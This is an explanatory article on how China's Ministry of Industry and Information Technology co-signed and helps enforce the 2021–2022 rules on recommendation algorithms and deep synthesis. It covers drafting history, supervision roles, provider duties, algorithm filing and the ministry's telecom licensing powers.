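# China's industry ministry (MIIT) and the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

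## The two rules and how the ministry came to sign them

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions are China's first two binding rules on algorithms. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions cover systems that choose what internet users see, such as news feeds, search filters and rankings, and systems that dispatch work to delivery riders. The Deep Synthesis Provisions cover the use of generative algorithms to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Both are departmental rules, which central government departments make and which rank below laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted both and leads on them, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signed them. China's 2023 measures on generative AI built on both rules.

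MIIT is a ministry of the State Council. It regulates the telecom and internet industry and also promotes manufacturing and technology, so it polices many of the companies it is supposed to help grow. The two rules mostly refer to it as the telecommunications authority, a term that also covers its provincial arms, the communications administrations. Its involvement with the internet predates CAC. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the bureau that later became MIIT created and ran China's early registries of non-commercial websites, while commercial sites needed a licence.

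CAC is a less ordinary body. Jamie Horsley's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces its origins. In May 2011 the State Council's General Office set up a State Internet Information Office inside the government's information office, which was itself the state nameplate of a Communist Party propaganda office. In 2014 the State Council reorganised the new office and authorised it to manage online content and enforce the law on it. Its Chinese name stayed the same, but its English name became CAC. In March 2018 a State Council notice described CAC as one institution with two nameplates and listed it among the bodies directly under the party's Central Committee. Three laws, on cybersecurity (2016), data security (2021) and personal information (2021), have extended its remit well beyond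 content. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion. CAC does not publish its internal structure or, unlike MIIT, its annual budget.

### Two orders, ten months apart

| | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions | Deep Synthesis Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for comment (CAC alone) | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| Adoption at a CAC executive meeting | 16 November 2021 | 3 November 2022 |
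| Signature | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Order number | 9 | 12 |
| Signatories | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |

The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's top antitrust authority, signed only the first rule. Minister Xiao Yaqing signed the first rule for MIIT, and his successor, Jin Zhuanglong, signed the second.

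Both orders state, in the same formula, that a meeting of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) deliberated and adopted the rule and that the other bodies agreed to it. The wording appears in the Chinese text at the end of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) and in the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the official text of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Neither order mentions a meeting at MIIT. That is a little odd, because the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the statute on how China makes law, provides that ministerial or commission meetings decide on departmental rules (Article 95) and that the head of the department signs them into force (Article 96). MIIT may well have held such a meeting, but the orders present it only as agreeing to a text that the CAC adopted.

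### From CAC's drafts to joint orders

CAC published each draft in its own name. Most of what came before and after happened in private, and the fullest account is Sheehan's, which draws partly on conversations with advisers to the drafters. CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have written both texts. A draft of this kind goes first to CAC's other bureaus and then to the relevant ministries, after which CAC publishes it for comment. A revised version goes back to the ministries before the final text appears, sometimes with other agencies as co-issuers. The procedure varies from rule to rule, but Sheehan thinks CAC followed it for these two. If so, MIIT probably had two chances to comment on each text, including one before the draft was public.

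DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) includes, in Chinese, CAC's explanatory note to the second draft. The note lists visits to companies, research institutes and universities, then seminars with technical and legal experts, then the drafting, but doesn't mention consultation with ministries.

MIIT had by then put its name to CAC's wider programme. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On 17 September 2021, while the first draft was still open for comment, CAC and eight other bodies released general guidance on the governance of online algorithms. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) lists MIIT, the police, the market regulator, the party's Publicity Department, and the authorities for education, science, culture and broadcasting.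 The Publicity Department and those four authorities did not sign the binding rule at the end of that December.

### Article 3 and the division of supervision

The drafts and final texts differ most clearly in Article 3 of each rule, which sets out who supervises. The August 2021 draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), made CAC alone responsible for supervision, management and law enforcement nationwide, with its provincial offices doing the same locally. The final article gives CAC "overall coordination" of governance and of the related supervision, and makes the telecommunications, public security and market regulation departments responsible for supervision "on the basis of their respective duties and responsibilities". The same split applies in the provinces.

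Other articles changed to match. In the draft, CAC alone graded algorithms by risk; under the final Article 23, it does so jointly with the other three agencies. The draft referred to CAC's partners in security assessments only as "relevant competent departments", but Article 28 now names them. Each of the four agencies can impose the rule's penalties within its own field, a power the draft had largely kept for CAC. A new Article 34 makes all four responsible for interpreting the rule. Graham Webster's summary of the changes for DigiChina lists the larger number of agencies first.

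Any algorithm that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must be registered. In the final text, as in the draft, only CAC and its provincial offices accept filings, issue filing numbers and cancel them. MIIT therefore gained a role in supervision and interpretation but not in running the registry, which Sheehan considers the most consequential feature of the two rules.

The second rule followed the same pattern. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the deep synthesis draft on 28 January 2022, exactly four weeks after the four-agency order. The draft's Article 3 borrowed the new language of overall coordination but left out the sentence about other departments. In DigiChina's translation, CAC alone inspects providers, punishes them and interprets the rule. By November, CAC's final text had restored the telecommunications authority and the police to Article 3, and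 Article 21 had all three bodies carrying out inspections according to their duties. The clause reserving interpretation to CAC was removed and not replaced. CAC probably makes rules this way as a matter of course, publishing a draft alone and adding partners at the end. It had just agreed to share supervision of a closely related field, so the January draft is hard to read as a bid for sole control.

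### Why a joint order

One explanation is that the law left little choice. When a matter falls within the authority of two or more State Council departments, Article 92 of the Legislation Law (current numbering) requires either the State Council to make an administrative regulation or the departments concerned to make a rule jointly. The National People's Congress amended and renumbered the law in March 2023, after both orders were issued, but Wang (2023), in the official explanation of the amendment, *关于《中华人民共和国立法法（修正草案）》的说明*, lists no change to joint rulemaking.

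Article 91 also bars a departmental rule from increasing the issuing department's powers or reducing its statutory duties without a basis in higher law. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), a decision amending the procedure for making rules, contains the same bar and took effect in May 2018, before the ministers signed. This limit helps explain the phrase "on the basis of their respective duties" in Article 3. MIIT could not give itself new authority over algorithms by signing; it could only apply the powers it already held, chiefly those over telecom licences.

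The legal explanation fits the list of signatories rather well, since in both rules the departments named in Article 3 are exactly the ones that co-signed. It fits the rules' subject matter less well. The first rule protects workers when an algorithm sets their shifts and pay, yet no labour authority signed it. Article 24 of the second requires providers in online publishing, culture and audiovisual services to comply with the requirements of those sectors' regulators. None of those regulators signed it, although the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator had co-signed CAC's 2019 rule on online audio and video. Article 92 can therefore explain why the orders had to be joint once several departments had a named role, but not why those departments were given one.

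Sheehan describes China's ministries as competitive and often at odds, with CAC as the hub. In this account, CAC writes the draft, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries, and brings in other agencies as co-signatories at the end, which secures their support and adds enforcement capacity. The best evidence of bargaining is Article 15 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, which forbids providers to use algorithms to unreasonably restrict or disrupt other providers or to engage in monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely asked for this article when CAC was seeking co-signatories. The market regulator did not sign the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and they have no competition clause, as one would expect if the regulator had asked for Article 15.

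The evidence is somewhat weaker than it first looks, because Article 13 of the August draft already banned the use of algorithms for self-preferencing and "improper competition", in a long list of forbidden manipulations. The final text dropped self-preferencing, moved unfair competition into its own article and added bans on monopoly and on obstructing rivals' services. CAC had therefore considered competition before the market regulator's name appeared on any version of the rules, although the regulator may have raised it in the earlier round of consultation.

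CAC's own legal position may also explain why MIIT signed. As Horsley explains in a DigiChina article, State Council agencies issue departmental rules, and CAC has issued rules under that label since 2017 although it is not formally part of the State Council. The personal information law refers to "CAC provisions" where one would expect "departmental rules", which suggests that the two may differ. Horsley finds the extent of CAC's direct rulemaking power unclear outside online content and cross-border data transfers. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions go well beyond content to cover prices, working hours and competition. MIIT is unquestionably a State Council ministry, so its signature would make such an order easier to defend as a binding departmental rule.

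This last step is an inference, since Horsley does not apply the argument to the two rules and Sheehan does not make it. The 2023 amendment to the law gives it a little support. Citing existing statutes and practical need, according to Wang, the amendment added "bodies prescribed by law" to those that may make departmental rules. CAC would fit that description, but Wang does not name it. In the same month, CAC issued 58 articles of procedure for its penalties and other enforcement, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Procedural Rules for Cyber Law Enforcement* (2023). This filled one of the gaps Horsley had pointed to. If doubts about CAC's standing played a part in 2021 and 2022, they should count for less now.

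The combination of law and bargaining is the best supported of the three explanations. Doubts about CAC's powers may have made co-signatories more welcome, but they cannot explain why these particular ones were chosen, since any State Council ministry would have served the same purpose.

### What MIIT contributed

No source traces a clause in either rule to MIIT. Sheehan traces several provisions to their origins without mentioning MIIT: the competition clause to the market regulator, the protection of workers to a magazine exposé on delivery riders, and the term "deep synthesis" to a report by the technology company Tencent.

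The final rules contain one addition that MIIT might have requested, but an added topic is poor evidence of which signatory asked for it. Article 7 of each final rule requires providers to have systems against telecom and online fraud, which neither draft did. Telecom fraud is plainly a concern of MIIT as the telecommunications authority, but it is at least as much a concern of the police, who also signed both orders. The same two articles also gained a requirement for ethics review of technology, a subject that belongs more naturally to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which signed neither order.

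MIIT's example may have influenced the algorithm registry. Sheehan places the algorithm filing in a long Chinese tradition of registration systems, including the website registries of MIIT's predecessor. But the registry has other possible sources. A Chinese legal scholar called for an algorithm registry in 2016, CAC built a registry for blockchain services in 2019, and an expert whom CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

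The best-documented contribution came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, before there was any draft to sign. CAICT in effect leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies, universities and state institutions founded in 2017. In early 2019 CAC asked the alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. In its first year the committee took up recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the automatic detection of illegal content.

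The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms, under which companies would protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance, and by 2020 the alliance was offering an official evaluation and certificate for the news systems. The committee's work on deepfakes was mostly gathering information. From January 2020 it asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes, and it began developing methods for testing detectors and a prototype system for managing fabricated video.

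Some of this resembles what CAC later made compulsory. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions give users a right to switch recommendations off, and they also require "positive" content. Sheehan says the committee let CAC learn about the technologies and try out possible interventions, and gave outsiders a preview of where regulation was heading. He does not claim that it wrote any of the provisions. CAC had commissioned the committee, and nothing in Sheehan's account shows MIIT directing the work or using it to press for particular provisions, so the expertise from the ministry's think tank did not necessarily reflect the ministry's views.

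## What the rules require of providers

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions apply to anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide an internet information service in mainland China. Article 2, in DigiChina's translation, lists five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise what each user sees, rank and select items, filter search results, and dispatch work or make decisions. The list is open-ended. Because it includes generative algorithms, these provisions covered deepfake apps and text generators before the Deep Synthesis Provisions added detailed duties for them.

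### Recommendation algorithms

Many of the first rule's duties concern content. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and keep prohibited information out of circulation. Article 9 requires them to maintain a database of features for recognising unlawful and harmful material. When they find unlawful material, they must stop transmitting it, keep the records and report it to CAC's offices and other relevant departments. When they find algorithm-generated content without a label, they must add one before it circulates further. Article 10 bars them from recording keywords for unlawful or harmful material as the user interests or tags that drive recommendations. CAC's draft had also banned discriminatory or biased tags, but the final text dropped that ban.

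Article 11 requires providers to have a procedure for manual intervention and to actively show content in line with mainstream values on front pages, trending searches, ranked lists and pop-up windows. This is in some tension with Article 14, which forbids them to suppress information, over-recommend it, or manipulate rankings, search results and trending topics. The Chinese wording reduces the conflict slightly because it links the ban to influencing public opinion or evading supervision. Together, the two articles seem to require companies to favour official values in trending lists while forbidding them to favour themselves or paying clients.

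Providers must clearly tell users that the service uses a recommendation algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner" (Article 16). Under Article 17, they must offer either a version that ignores the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the provider must stop them immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags attached to them, and a provider whose algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests must give them an explanation.

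Four articles protect particular groups. Providers may not push content to minors that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, or use algorithms to get them addicted (Article 18). They must adapt services to older people and watch for fraud against them (Article 19). Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest, including in the algorithms that allocate orders and set hours (Article 20). Sellers may not charge consumers unreasonably different prices based on their habits or preferences (Article 21).

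Articles 20 and 21 set no figures, and regulators have since had to spell out what they expect. According to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for sectors such as food delivery, ride-hailing and e-commerce appeared in January 2026. Separate rules on platform pricing took effect that April. According to Han Kun Law Offices' list of new rules for December 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, the market regulator and CAC issued the pricing rules, and MIIT was not involved as an issuer.

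### Deep synthesis services

The second rule, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), divides responsibility among providers, technical supporters and users. A technical supporter might be a company that supplies a voice-cloning model to someone else's app. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has an English version.

Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's social credit code or the state's online identity service. They may not let unverified users publish information. Article 10 requires them to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, by technical or manual means. They must also keep logs and act against users who make unlawful or harmful material.

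Under the official Chinese text, providers must also report such material to the cyberspace department, which means CAC and its local offices, and to other relevant authorities. AGORA's English text mistranslates the recipient as "the telecommunications department", which would mean that MIIT received information about content directly.

Article 14 requires providers and technical supporters that offer editing of faces, voices or other biometric information to prompt the user to notify the person being edited and get that person's separate consent. They don't have to obtain the consent themselves. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of China's AI rules, interprets this as requiring a separate consent window in the editing process.

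Article 13 requires app stores to check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis apps, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that break state rules. This leaves a few large companies checking thousands of small ones, and some have interpreted the duty broadly. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 and told developers that deep synthesis required permits, including one from MIIT. Neither rule creates such a permit, so the store was presumably referring to telecom licensing. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) says that the stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have since tightened vetting and rechecked apps they already listed.

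### Labels

Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to add a mark to everything their services generate or edit, in a way that doesn't interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where content could confuse or mislead the public. This covers text that imitates a human writer or speaker, synthetic and cloned voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and the output of any other function that generates or significantly alters content. Providers of other deep synthesis services need only offer a labelling tool and tell users about it. Article 18 prohibits anyone from removing or hiding the marks.

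The 2022 text didn't specify what a mark should contain, and it required only that labels be "in a reasonable position". The labelling measures of March 2025, which the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out in full, add these details. They require visible or audible labels on content under Article 17 and specify the position for each medium; a video, for example, needs one on its opening screen. The marks under Article 16 must include metadata in the file that identifies the provider and the item. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

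They also introduce a requirement that platforms distributing content check the metadata of user uploads. If the metadata confirms that the content is synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If only the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If the platform itself detects traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected synthetic. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling materials.

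The measures are looser in one respect than the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which they build on. Article 9 of the measures lets a provider supply content without a visible label at a user's request, if the user agreement sets out the user's responsibilities and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. Article 17 of the Provisions has no such exception. Article 11 of the measures still requires compliance with departmental rules, so it is somewhat unclear how the exception fits with Article 17.

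MIIT issued the measures jointly with CAC, the police and the broadcasting regulator. The notice went to CAC's local offices and to MIIT's provincial arms, the communications administrations, which received it as part of their own work.

### Security assessments

Three articles require security assessments. Article 27 of the recommendation rule covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 20 of the deep synthesis rule covers new products and functions with the same potential. Article 15 of the deep synthesis rule covers models and templates that generate or edit faces, voices and other biometric information, or objects and scenes that might affect national security, the national image or the public interest. Under Article 15, both providers and technical supporters must assess these tools themselves or hire a professional body to do so.

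For some time providers had little guidance on what an algorithm assessment should contain. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published basic security requirements for generative AI, covering training data, models and safety measures. Jia Kai, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, calls this the first national text to set substantive requirements for such assessments, and notes that it isn't mandatory. MIIT has a role in these assessments but not in algorithm filing.

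### Algorithm filing, step by step

A provider first has to decide whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Neither rule defines these terms, so lawyers borrow the definition in a separate CAC regulation on security assessments. It covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming, mini-programs and other listed services, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people. *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide by Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru from the law firm Guantao, advises companies to read the test broadly, because almost any information service for the public might meet it.

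The filing duty covers recommendation providers, deep synthesis providers and technical supporters of deep synthesis. Since 2023, it has also covered generative AI providers. The duty is least clear for technical supporters. Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions says that they should file "with reference to" the rule for providers, but it does not repeat the public opinion test. Han Kun's 2026 overview still applies the test to them.

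The provider then has 10 working days from the start of the service to submit its details through CAC's online system. These include the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, also lists a signed undertaking and a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. Liu Tianlong (2025) says in an article on the filing duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, that companies must also set up a body to oversee algorithm security and have a plan for incidents.

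CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. If not, it refuses and explains why. The provider must display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. It has 10 working days to report any change and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service.

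CAC can cancel a filing that a provider obtained with false information. It must cancel a filing if the provider loses a relevant business permit or has its website shut down because of a grave violation (Article 33). Other agencies can therefore indirectly cause a filing to be cancelled. For example, if MIIT withdrew a provider's telecom licence for a grave violation, CAC would have to cancel the provider's filing.

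Liu counted 940 deep synthesis algorithms in the registry as of April 2024. Liu finds that the public entries give little detail because providers largely decide what to disclose.

### Notification or licence?

Chinese lawyers disagree about what kind of legal act a filing is. Because departmental rules have limited authority, CAC needs a firmer basis in higher law if filing is really a licence than if it is only a way to collect information.

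The best argument for treating filing as notification comes from the text of the first rule. Article 24 lets a provider launch first and file afterwards. Article 25 requires CAC to accept the filing when the materials are complete, and gives it no power to refuse an algorithm for being dangerous or badly designed. On this view, as Liu summarises it, a filing gives the government information for later policy and enforcement, but does not grant the provider a right or relieve it of liability if the algorithm causes harm.

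Article 13 of the second rule makes app stores check the filings of deep synthesis apps and lets them refuse an app. A developer that depends on those stores may therefore need its filing number before launch, even if Article 24 allows it to launch without one. In Liu's account, supporters of the licence view argue that the authority has to confirm detailed information about the algorithm and that a product cannot enter the market without a filing. This is wrong as a description of Article 24, but it is a much better description of how a deep synthesis app reaches users.

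Liu rejects both views, along with a third, that filing is an official confirmation that others can rely on. Liu argues that the authority checks only the form of the materials, which is not enough to give a filing that effect. Liu instead considers filing a "factual act", a step that has no direct effect on rights and prepares for later supervision. But in the same article Liu calls for strict review and firm approval in advance, which would turn filing into the entry barrier that Liu says it is not. Liu also rejects the licence view partly because a barrier would hold back technology, but that is a reason to oppose a licence requirement and does not show that none exists.

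*行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (Wang Youhai, 2023) covers administrative filing in general, which appears in about 110 Chinese laws and 270 administrative regulations. Wang argues that filing is a legal duty to supply information, not a mere factual act, that it should not prohibit the activity itself, and that agencies abuse it when they use it as a disguised licence. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) takes a similar position on generative AI and proposes defining the authority's task as receiving materials and reviewing procedure.

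As written, the first rule, on recommendation algorithms, requires providers to notify regulators rather than obtain a licence. For apps that generate content, the requirements are closer to a licensing system, and the rules on generative AI have strengthened the case for seeing them that way.

### What later rules kept and changed

| Rule | Issued by | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | CAC, MIIT and five other departments | 15 August 2023 |
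| Measures on labelling synthetic content | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, broadcasting regulator | 1 September 2025 |
| Trial measures on AI ethics review | MIIT and nine other departments | March 2026 |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | CAC and four other departments | July 2026 |
| Measures on digital virtual humans | CAC alone | Draft, April 2026 |

The 2023 measures were made in much the same way as the first two rules. CAC published the draft on its own in April 2023, and seven departments issued the final text in July. Fujio Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the draft as strongly regulatory and the final version as an abrupt turn towards innovation. MIIT was one of the seven, alongside the planning, education and science authorities, so the change can't be credited to MIIT in particular.

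Article 17 of the measures kept the security assessment and the algorithm filing for generative services that can influence public opinion. A separate filing for large models has developed alongside them. According to the Guangzhou guide, provincial CAC offices forward these applications to the national office, while services that only call a model already on file go through a simpler registration. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says generative AI providers subject to filing must complete it before launch. This requirement removes the strongest textual argument for treating filing as mere notification.

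The ethics measures of 2026 changed MIIT's position most. Neither original rule specifies how to conduct the ethics review it requires. The new measures, on which MIIT leads, require organisations that develop AI to set up ethics committees and require outside experts to review three high-risk categories. One category is algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values, which overlaps heavily with the group that must file with CAC. The expert review is the most demanding step, but Han Kun's 2026 overview notes that a service can skip it if it has already filed under the earlier rules and that process included an ethics review. In April 2026 MIIT began piloting the system in ten provinces and municipalities.

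The rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, replace some of the earlier rules' vague terms with numerical thresholds. A provider must submit a security assessment to the provincial CAC office when it launches such a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* reports that the draft rules on digital virtual humans would also require security assessments and algorithm filing. In May 2026, CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission also issued opinions on AI agents, a policy document that creates no binding duties.

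Neither original rule appears to have changed since it took effect. Han Kun's overview and Legal 500 both treat the two as current law and mention no amendment. But the State Council's Measures on Internet Information Services, which both rules cite as a legal basis, may change soon. In July 2026 CAC proposed expanding those measures from 27 articles to 94. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) describes the current version as a narrow regime focused on market access, which the draft would replace with rules for the whole life of an online service. The draft would also require providers to keep verifying users' account information, according to Mok's *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (2026). Iteya, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *China Legal Update*, still listed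 the text as a draft in late August.

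## How telecom licensing gives the ministry a hold on providers

The penalties in the two rules are light for what the rules require. Article 31 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, in DigiChina's translation, covers breaches such as failing to file an algorithm, manipulating rankings or not letting users turn recommendations off. CAC, MIIT, the police or the market regulator first warns or publicly criticises the provider and orders it to fix the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the agency orders it to suspend information updates and fines it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000 at most). These penalties apply only where no law or State Council regulation already sets one.

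Article 32 requires each agency to handle a second group of breaches under existing laws, regulations and departmental rules, and sets no penalty of its own. These breaches include spreading prohibited information, harming minors, mistreating delivery riders, price discrimination and skipping a security assessment.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions contain no fines. Article 22 refers every breach to existing laws and State Council regulations. Article 21 lets CAC or another competent authority act directly when it finds a significant information security risk, by requiring a provider or technical supporter to suspend information updates, new registrations or other services while removing the risk.

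### Why the fines are low

The limit comes from the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in January 2021. Under Article 13, a departmental rule may fill in the details of penalties that a law or State Council regulation already provides. Where no such law or regulation exists, the only penalties the rule may create are a warning, public criticism or a fine, and the State Council caps the fine. A 2021 State Council notice on applying the law sets the usual cap at 100,000 yuan. The top fine in Article 31 of the recommendation algorithm rules is therefore the highest that CAC and its co-signatories could normally set without special approval.

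Revoking a licence is a separate type of penalty. Guangdong's guidance on the revised law lists it among thirteen types, along with closure and restrictions on business activity, and explains that rules made by local governments may create only warnings, criticism and limited fines. The same limit applies to departmental rules. MIIT's 2017 measures on telecom licensing, for example, set fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan and leave unlicensed operation to be punished under a State Council regulation, which sets much heavier penalties.

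The suspension of information updates in Article 31 is harder to explain because it looks like a restriction on business activity, which a departmental rule can't create by itself. CAC could defend it as a way of stopping a violation rather than punishing it, or as the use of a power in the Cybersecurity Law, but the text doesn't make clear which applies.

The Penalty Law explains why the fines are low and why the rules do not create a new power to revoke licences. The drafters could still have restated revocation powers that higher law already contained, but they chose to refer to those laws instead. This allows penalties to rise without any change to the rules, as has already happened. Fang Yu, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, describes the Cybersecurity Law as the main parent law for rules on online content, and reports that the amendments in force since 1 January 2026 increased platforms'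 liability for failing to monitor content or cooperate with regulators.

### Who needs a licence and who needs a filing

MIIT's main powers over providers come from two State Council regulations that predate CAC. One is the Telecommunications Regulations, quoted in MIIT's 2022 list of the licences it administers (*工业和信息化部主管的行政许可事项清单*). Article 7 bars anyone from running a telecom business without a licence. Under Article 9, value-added services, which include online information services, need a licence from MIIT if they cover two or more provinces, and from the local communications administration if they cover only one.

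The other regulation is the Measures on Internet Information Services of 2000. Under its 2011 text, a service that provides information or web production for payment is commercial and needs a telecom licence. A service that provides public information free of charge is non-commercial and needs only an ICP filing. Han Kun's list of new rules for December 2024 includes a further revision, in force since 20 January 2025. This revision was part of a wider State Council decision. According to Guangdong's drug regulator, online information services about drugs and medical devices now need a filing instead of an approval under that decision.

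The line between commercial and non-commercial services is not entirely clear. Under the wording of the Measures, a company that charges nobody for its chatbot could claim to be a non-commercial provider. It would lose that claim once it sold a subscription, because Article 11 bars non-commercial providers from offering paid services.

MIIT's *电信业务经营许可管理办法* (2017), the measures on telecom licensing, set the conditions for a licence. The applicant must be a company with suitable staff, premises and technical plans, and registered capital of at least 1 million yuan to operate in one province or 10 million to operate in several. The authority has 60 days to decide, not counting any expert review, and the licence lasts five years. The company reports every year on its business and on how it has carried out network and information security measures.

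Two other articles give MIIT more influence over how a company operates than its telecom role suggests. Article 26 requires licence holders to have systems for detecting illegal information and assessing the security of new services, which overlaps with the requirements of the algorithm rules. Article 13 allows the authority to attach special conditions to a licence. In principle, MIIT could use these to impose duties on algorithms, although under the measures the penalty for breaching a licence's terms is only a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan.

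The ICP filing is lighter but still compulsory. Under the *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法*, which MIIT revised in January 2024, the website owner submits details through MIIT's online system, often through its hosting company. The communications administration has 20 working days to issue a number if the materials are complete, and it reviews each filing annually. MIIT's 2022 list nonetheless includes this filing among its administrative licences, under the name "approval". The legal argument over whether algorithm filing is really a licence has a precedent in MIIT's own system, where websites cannot operate without a registration that is called a filing.

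In July 2023 MIIT extended filing to mobile apps. Since September 2023, operators have had to file new apps before launch, and they had until the end of March 2024 to file existing ones. The operator applies through its hosting company or an app store, and the communications administration of its home province handles the filing. An operator that charges for its app's service also needs the telecom licence.

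### Suspension and revocation

Article 19 of the Measures on Internet Information Services lets the communications administration confiscate any gains from operating without a telecom licence and fine the operator three to five times their value. If the gains are below 50,000 yuan, or there are none, the fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, by comparison, cap fines at 100,000 yuan. In serious cases the administration can also order the website to close.

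A company can lose its licence in several ways, most importantly over content. Article 15 of the Measures lists nine categories of forbidden information, including material that endangers national security, incites ethnic hatred or spreads rumours that disturb social order. If a commercial provider produces or spreads such material, Article 20 requires the authority that issued its licence to order it to suspend business and make corrections, and in the worst cases to revoke the licence. Under Article 23, a provider also faces revocation in grave cases if it fails to stop transmitting plainly forbidden material, keep records and report it. Non-commercial sites face temporary or permanent closure on the same grounds.

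Under the licensing measures, the authority can also withdraw a licence that officials granted improperly. It must cancel one that has expired or that the company can no longer use because another agency has penalised it.

These grounds cover some parts of the algorithm rules much better than others. A provider directly risks its telecom licence if its recommendation feed spreads forbidden material, but not, at least under the Measures, if its algorithm overcharges loyal customers or gives delivery riders impossible schedules. Other laws fill part of this gap. In grave cases under the personal information law, for example, the regulator can notify the licensing authority to revoke a permit. MIIT's hold is still strongest where the rules deal with content, which is CAC's field, and weaker on most of the protections for workers and consumers.

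Under Article 27 of the ICP filing rules, if a free website's legal violations require it to suspend or end its service, the communications administration may close it on the written opinion of a legally authorised agency at the same level. The administration does not have to investigate the content itself. The Measures contain no equivalent procedure for licensed companies, but Article 18 divides the work in a similar way. Telecom authorities supervise the service, while other listed departments supervise content. The list predates CAC and does not include it.

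### Cutting off access

MIIT can take an unlicensed provider offline without the provider's cooperation, because it also licenses the companies that connect the provider to the internet. Article 20 of the 2017 licensing measures bars basic telecom operators, which must be at least 51% state-owned, from supplying network access or other telecom resources to anyone who needs a licence and lacks one. Article 24 bars hosting and access companies, which must lease their capacity from licensed operators, from serving a business without a licence or a website without an ICP filing.

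Article 24 also requires hosting companies to check customers' identities, connect their management systems to the telecommunications authority's, and monitor the websites they host for illegal content. If they find content that is clearly forbidden, they must cut off the site, keep the records and report it. They must also suspend or end service to an illegal website when the authority tells them to. The ICP filing rules require the same for any site that a communications administration has closed.

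Hosting companies face small fines of up to 30,000 yuan under the licensing measures, and 10,000 yuan for connecting a site without an ICP filing. They are probably under more pressure because they need a telecom licence, which they must renew every five years with the same authority that gives them these orders.

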